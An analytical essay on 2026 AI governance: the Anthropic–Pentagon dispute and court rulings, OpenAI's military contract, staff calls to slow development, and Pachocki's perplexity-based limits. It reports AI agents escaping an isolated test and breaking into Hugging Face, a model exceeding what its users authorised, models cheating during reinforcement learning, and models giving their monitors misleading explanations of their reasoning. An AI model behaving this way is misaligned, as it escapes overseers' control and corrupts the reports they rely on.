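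The argument about competition probably mattered more than the difficulty of restricting general-purpose models. A general-purpose model is harder to restrict than a missile guidance system, because the same model can plan deliveries of food or ammunition. But the 2018 pledge covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, so selling a general-purpose model would not obviously have broken it. Anthropic made a similar argument about competition a year later when it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy.

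Google's military business has grown since then. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic and xAI, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. In December, it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The most detailed account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had made special versions for them and allowed them to do things that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations. However, it always prohibited two uses:

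- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon did not seem to regard the prohibitions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

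In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, for different reasons. It kept the one on autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Safety training teaches this kind of technical judgement.

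Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Human analysts could never study everyone's records, but AI could combine them into a profile of each person. A developer may notice this possibility before legislators do, but it has no special authority to decide what the law should allow.

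#### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth published a new AI strategy. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and he wanted the department to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

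Hegseth may well be right about software that sorts maintenance records, because its mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. But imperfect alignment in a weapon that fires without human approval could kill civilians or American soldiers. A clause that covers every AI contract applies equally to both. The 30-day target also leaves little time for independent testing, given that GPT-4's testers reportedly needed two months to find some of its dangers.

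#### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Then he gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and exclude it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

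Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

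Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. That comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the contract. The company had an interest in giving the court a high estimate, but more than a hundred corporate customers had already contacted it with doubts about continuing to work together.

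### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth argued that the president and the officials he appoints, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to pay for a weapon, but neither can remove the head of a private company who has made a bad decision about national defence. The argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad values, because if one supplier can overrule elected officials to prevent surveillance, another could do so to stop the military from defending an ally its owners dislike.

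The government also had a practical concern, that an attack might leave no time to ask Anthropic for an exception to either limit. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably worry that it might object to a future one.

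Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought the California court had underestimated how much uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

This uncertainty is worse with an AI model because a buyer cannot fully inspect what the developer has trained it to do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The government conceded in California that the same is true of models from Anthropic's rivals. Still, a buyer may reasonably feel safer with a black box from a supplier that shares its view of what the product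 is for.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a private company having the power to forbid them. This narrows the practical disagreement, but the public would have to rely on the intentions of present and future officials.

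#### How far the argument goes

This is a strong case for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyers accepted in *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. But the Pentagon could choose a different model for the military without stopping a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

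The argument for deferring to elected officials is also stronger on questions of law and values than on whether a product works. A president can authorise an autonomous weapon, but that does not affect whether it hits the right target. An engineer who says that a model confuses civilians with soldiers gives officials information they need to decide lawfully. Letting the engineer report this and the government decide would be safer than treating such warnings as disloyalty.

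The two sides still describe Anthropic's limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November CNBC interview in which Michael said the company prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The undisputed facts in the California case include only the two limits at the end of the negotiations. Michael may have been referring to earlier terms, but the court record is better evidence because both sides could challenge it.

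### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified military networks. OpenAI said the models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. At first sight, the Pentagon seemed to have agreed to terms it had refused Anthropic.

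The contract language OpenAI published was less strict than the summary. It allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules in force at the time, so the government could not loosen the limits just by changing its policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the military would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

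OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, that it would operate its own safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not neutral, but it is fair to ask what OpenAI would do if it detected a use that the Pentagon considered lawful and OpenAI did not.

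The comparison does not clearly favour either company. Anthropic had clearer prohibitions but could not see whether the military was following them. OpenAI had more control over the system while it was running, though its wording was weaker. That control could protect people only if OpenAI were willing to use it against a customer that had just punished Anthropic for objecting.

Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the new terms. OpenAI's staff and customers were watching how the company handled the same two uses, so a contract that omitted them would have been embarrassing. The Pentagon may instead have accepted OpenAI's language because it mostly restated existing law. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the full contract and its earlier drafts.

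### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts ruled differently, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Latest decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
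| Whether Anthropic needed a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Whether the government retaliated for speech | Yes | No |

In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had suggested that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, but then backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also kept discussing the use of Mythos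 with Anthropic after calling the company a threat to national security. Lin concluded that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but that the wider measures were illegal.

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

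In September, two of the three judges upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported, but they held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train it to refuse tasks the military needed. They also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the exclusion, partly because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years.

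The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive conduct. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the same concern about how far the ruling could reach. Under the majority's reasoning, the government might exclude a software company merely because it can send updates or cut off customers who do not pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

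Unless the ruling changes, an American developer can lose all its Pentagon work for training safety limits into a model, even in good faith. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. Safety courses encourage these people to speak up, but after the Anthropic dispute, an executive who hears their concerns also has to consider how the government might respond.

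### When refusal only moves the work

A company that refuses is easiest to replace when many others can do the job. Suppose four companies could do it and each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. All four would refuse about 6% of the time. If one company's staff and leaders were certain to refuse, that would rise to 12.5%. If training instead raised the chance of refusal to 80% at every company, all four would refuse 41% of the time. Training one company thoroughly would therefore prevent much less of the work than persuading most people at all four.

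Real companies influence each other's decisions. One company's refusal can make it easier for others to refuse, because they can point to its example, but it can also make accepting more profitable, because fewer competitors remain. In 2026, OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but the contract went to OpenAI, which had reached its agreement almost immediately.

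The government also had nine months to replace Google in Project Maven, because Google announced its decision that long before the contract ended and kept working until then. Other companies already had image-recognition experts, so Google's refusal mainly shifted the work to them. The refusal gave Google's staff some control over what they built, which mattered to them, but it did not protect people living where the drones flew.

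Replacing Claude was harder because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, and other contractors had built Claude into their products. Hegseth said publicly that the military had better options, but the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

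The need to replace Claude raised costs for companies besides Anthropic. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. These costs give the military a reason to negotiate the next time a supplier objects, but also a reason to avoid depending on any one supplier, which would make the next refusal less effective.

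Mythos is the best example of a supplier with leverage. In April, while one of the designations was still in force, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic had something the government badly wanted and could not get elsewhere. But OpenAI had Astra five months later, so a lead like this may not last long.

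Anthropic's founding argument applies to refusals too, because a company far behind the frontier could refuse a contract without anyone noticing. But refusal is an unreliable way to protect the public if the company has to keep building more powerful systems to stay able to object to how people use them.

Delay can still be valuable. If replacing a supplier takes six months, the harmful use is delayed by six months, provided the old supplier's system isn't being used for it in the meantime. Legislators could use that time to pass a law. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other supplier, and the Pentagon's demand for all *lawful* uses would then no longer cover such surveillance. It would also address the government's objection to private companies setting the rules, because elected officials would have set them.

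### "A rival will build it anyway"

An American law would not stop China from building the same system. Much of the pressure on developers to help the military comes from the possibility that China will build it, which also underlies Google's reasons for dropping its pledge. If a rival state will build an autonomous weapon regardless, American engineers who refuse to build one might only leave their own country without it.

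This argument is weak for domestic surveillance. If the Chinese government uses AI to watch its own citizens, that gives the United States little military reason to watch Americans. Officials might want AI to find foreign spies, but they could ask for legal powers to do that without collecting everyone's records.

The argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that selects its own target can keep fighting. A country that refuses to build such drones could lose battles to one that has them. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his public statement of 26 February, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He objected to using them before they were reliable enough.

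Even in a war, rushing an unreliable weapon into service can be a mistake. If it attacks friendly troops or mistakes an exercise for an invasion, the country that deployed it will be the first to suffer. A rival's progress is a reason to research autonomous weapons and defences against them, but it is a reason to use a particular weapon now only if that weapon works well enough to help.

#### "Mutually assured deregulation"

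Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the broader belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. His article is mostly about civilian regulation, but Hegseth made a very similar comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

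- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
- Racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

He disputes the assumption of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the countries' best models on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That is a poor measure of military strength, and a gap that had narrowed by early 2025 could widen again. Still, if a rival can copy most advances within months, a government gains little by permanently giving up a safety rule for each one. A short lead is worth more if whoever gets there first wins a large and lasting prize, as in Gan's model of three labs.

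Abiri is less convincing when he disputes the assumption that regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and can encourage new products, as environmental standards did for electric cars. This may well be true of rules about disclosure or liability, but some precautions take time. A rule that requires three months of testing delays a model by up to three months, however clear the rule is.

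Abiri is most persuasive about security. He argues that without safeguards, a country's own AI systems could help its enemies spread disinformation in the near term and help small groups make biological weapons later. In the long term, countries might race to deploy systems that nobody can control. A country can win the race and still suffer all of these harms. For example, terrorists could misuse an American model even if their own country is behind in AI.

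He also thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because companies want less oversight and politicians like simple stories. In its 2025 comments on US plans for AI policy, for example, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Companies gain from such warnings, but that does not make them false. China's government does want to lead in AI.

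Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but his evidence does not support one country stopping alone. When AI capabilities spread quickly, a country gains little lasting advantage by rushing and prevents little harm by being the only one to refuse. This strengthens the case for safeguards that are useful whatever a rival does, such as protecting models from theft, and for limits that rival governments both accept. Those limits would have to come from talks like those the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026.

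## The 2026 campaign by AI company staff for a slower pace

Before 2026, few people at frontier developers publicly challenged the pace of their industry. The thirteen people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter mainly wanted to be able to criticise their employers safely. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow all the companies down. Alarm had spread that month after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

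### A letter to Washington

The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They wrote that leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They concluded that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

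*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for a pause. This made it easier to sign, because someone who thought today's models were safe could still want a way to slow development later. It also meant that no company had to change anything immediately.

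The first 1,134 signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 names a day later and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

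The employers were already willing to sign, so this was unlike the staff revolt over Project Maven and is weak evidence that employees can push reluctant employers. The campaign is much better evidence that people throughout the industry saw the same collective action problem. Axios noted that the signatories openly acknowledged that no single company could bear the consequences of slowing down alone.

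### Coxon's resignation and the staff coalition

On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on social media that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In an interview the next day, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. He said the worry grew gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped", and he did not point to any one decision that made him leave.

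A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times reported that his colleagues had been saying much the same in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote. Others then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published warnings. Six people told the reporters that some employees were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, a demand that went well beyond the July letter.

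Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its organisers wanted to help workers act together to hold their companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin acknowledged that many people were wondering whether to leave, but encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

A company can usually replace one researcher who resigns, but it would find it much harder to replace a coalition of fifty who refused the same task, especially if people at rival companies joined them. The reporters spoke to only about a dozen employees, so it is unclear how many would take part in such a refusal, which would put their jobs at much greater risk than signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed.

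### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

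He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives independent specialists the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
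3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Amodei agreed with almost all of Coxon's diagnosis but did not promise to slow down alone.

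Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believed that even one or two more years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down helps for much the same reason in Gan's model.

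Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He had told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI models, also supported the plan. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed.

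If Altman and Amodei both meant what they said, their situation resembled the version of the two-firm game in which each firm does best by matching the other. Each would then mainly need assurance that the other would keep his word. But an executive who intended to race regardless could also offer to slow down if everyone else did, since making the offer requires no sacrifice. Embedded evaluators could help distinguish sincere offers from insincere ones.

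The evaluators have already had some effect. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. However, Zvi thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

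### What the companies paused and what they released

Both companies did hold back some work, mostly by their own accounts:

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
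| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

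OpenAI's decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of a company giving something up. Exame (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI did so on the eve of its developer conference because the model had done worse in safety tests. It had not reliably kept to what its users authorised. This failing would also have made it a worse product, though, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also kept developing other models. The measurements it published in November included GPT-6.2 and a stronger model that it was using internally.

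Sales continued during these months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. This is consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, which allows training and technical progress to continue, but customers could easily have missed that anyone had slowed down.

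#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced the pretraining delay in the second part of his essay and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Safety training could matter directly in transfers like these, since people who have spent years making models more capable may need to learn how to test and secure them.

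Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. But Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of what he thinks the industry needs.

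Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up nearly half of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google must have started work on those models well before Anthropic announced the delay, so their release does not show how Google will respond to it.

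Outsiders cannot check the delay. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes that the company postponed something, because its October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

### What kept the companies from slowing down together

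In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that slows down may look less attractive to investors. Anthropic listed in November, but Altman postponed OpenAI's listing to 2027, telling Fortune that listing now would be unwise given worries about the safety of increasingly advanced systems. His decision shows that a chief executive can at least postpone this obstacle to slowing down, although he may have had other reasons for waiting.

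Distrust between the companies' leaders probably also made agreement harder. Altman would have had to trust Anthropic's leader, who had attacked OpenAI's Pentagon safeguards, to keep a promise that Anthropic could profit from breaking.

#### What antitrust law allows

The Irish Times reported that the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. US antitrust law leaves each company free to slow down on its own but restricts agreements between competitors. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

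Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out several ways for AI companies to work together:

- testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot
- telling one another about safety incidents and near misses
- sharing safety methods or computing power for safety research
- agreeing on technical standards
- agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

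The first four mostly add to what the companies know, and the industry already does some of them. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has an arrangement for sharing information. The risk is greater if they also exchange commercial secrets. A joint pause is riskier, because it could look like an agreement to limit production.

Good intentions may not protect such a pause from antitrust law. In 1978, an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their case is different, and no court appears to have ruled on a safety pause. But a lawyer would have good reason to warn a chief executive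 against agreeing to one informally with competitors.

Felstead points out that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating. From 2000 until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies accepted in joint guidelines that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Anthropic asked for new guidance on AI safety in 2024. Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies would need a government exemption. Competitors may lobby together for a law, which is roughly what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. A speed limit set by Congress would not require the companies to agree on anything.

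#### The American lead over China

Even a lawful agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is a much bigger problem, because a one-year delay would use up the United States' whole lead if China kept going at full speed. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, partly by tightening export limits on advanced chips. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States could manage this risk in other ways. If they are both wrong, a long slowdown depends on China agreeing to it.

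### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the race models, this means believing that whoever arrives first gets a very large prize. Altman appealed to a different reward in his reply, saying that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but they face no legal penalty if they break these promises. Gan found that each company still has the same reason to hurry, because the Accord does not limit their speed. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

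Still, the companies can build on the Accord, in which they agreed to establish standards and best practices. Having a government-approved subject to discuss could ease some of the legal worry about meeting, though that approval is unlikely to cover an agreement to stop training.

The Chinese response was also discouraging. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. Some of this is propaganda, but Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips while asking its government to cooperate on safety. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown would favor whoever was ahead when it began.

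Even so, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would be valuable even if both countries kept racing. But neither government agreed to slow down. Amodei has suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. Such a limit would require far more trust and inspection than the reporting channel does.

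In November, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which makes American legislation more likely. At the end of the month, Amodei offered them an outline under which developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it. They would have to admit outside evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. An authority could block the training or release of a model that failed safety standards matched to its abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* expects any broad restriction to lead to a clash with Trump, who can veto a bill.

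### A common limit based on perplexity

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, based partly on a measure called perplexity. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

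Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers calculate log-perplexity by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, reversing the sign and averaging the results, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to about 45% or more. The newest models have powerful skills in mathematics and cyberattacks that GPT-4 lacked, despite this seemingly small gain. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical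 probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they would be.

Perplexity is appealing because developers can track it before they know what a model can do. Tests for specific skills, such as hacking, can reveal a dangerous skill only if someone thought to test for it. Pachocki also expects perplexity to remain informative even if AI takes over much of the research.

#### Why companies cannot simply compare scores

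Two companies may split the same text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 50%. Both give the whole word a probability of 25%, but the log-perplexity is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring per character. They would still need to test every model on the same text, which is harder. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, which rivals cannot see. Publishing the sample would not work, because a company could then train its model on it. An independent body might keep a secret set of texts and run the test. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies as one weakness of his proposal, but thinks companies could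 find a way if they committed to transparency.

Another weakness of perplexity is that it measures only pretraining. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, are much more capable than earlier models but don't predict text any better. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in between. It could also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for its reward. Pachocki accepts the need for other measures.

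He did not specify a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not settle who would check that companies had reached the milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman supported the idea, but an agreement between companies to limit how good their products may be might raise antitrust concerns.

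OpenAI published its own scores without waiting for others to act, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed this and hoped other companies would do the same. Publishing the scores was a real concession, but a much smaller one than stopping at a given score would be.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Two days after Pachocki's proposal, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on debates inside both companies. More than two dozen people told her that the companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

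The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing them by cheating or getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also write down less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Pachocki wants to replace this kind of monitoring. Training people to read a model's reasoning more carefully would be of limited use if the model no longer wrote down the important parts.

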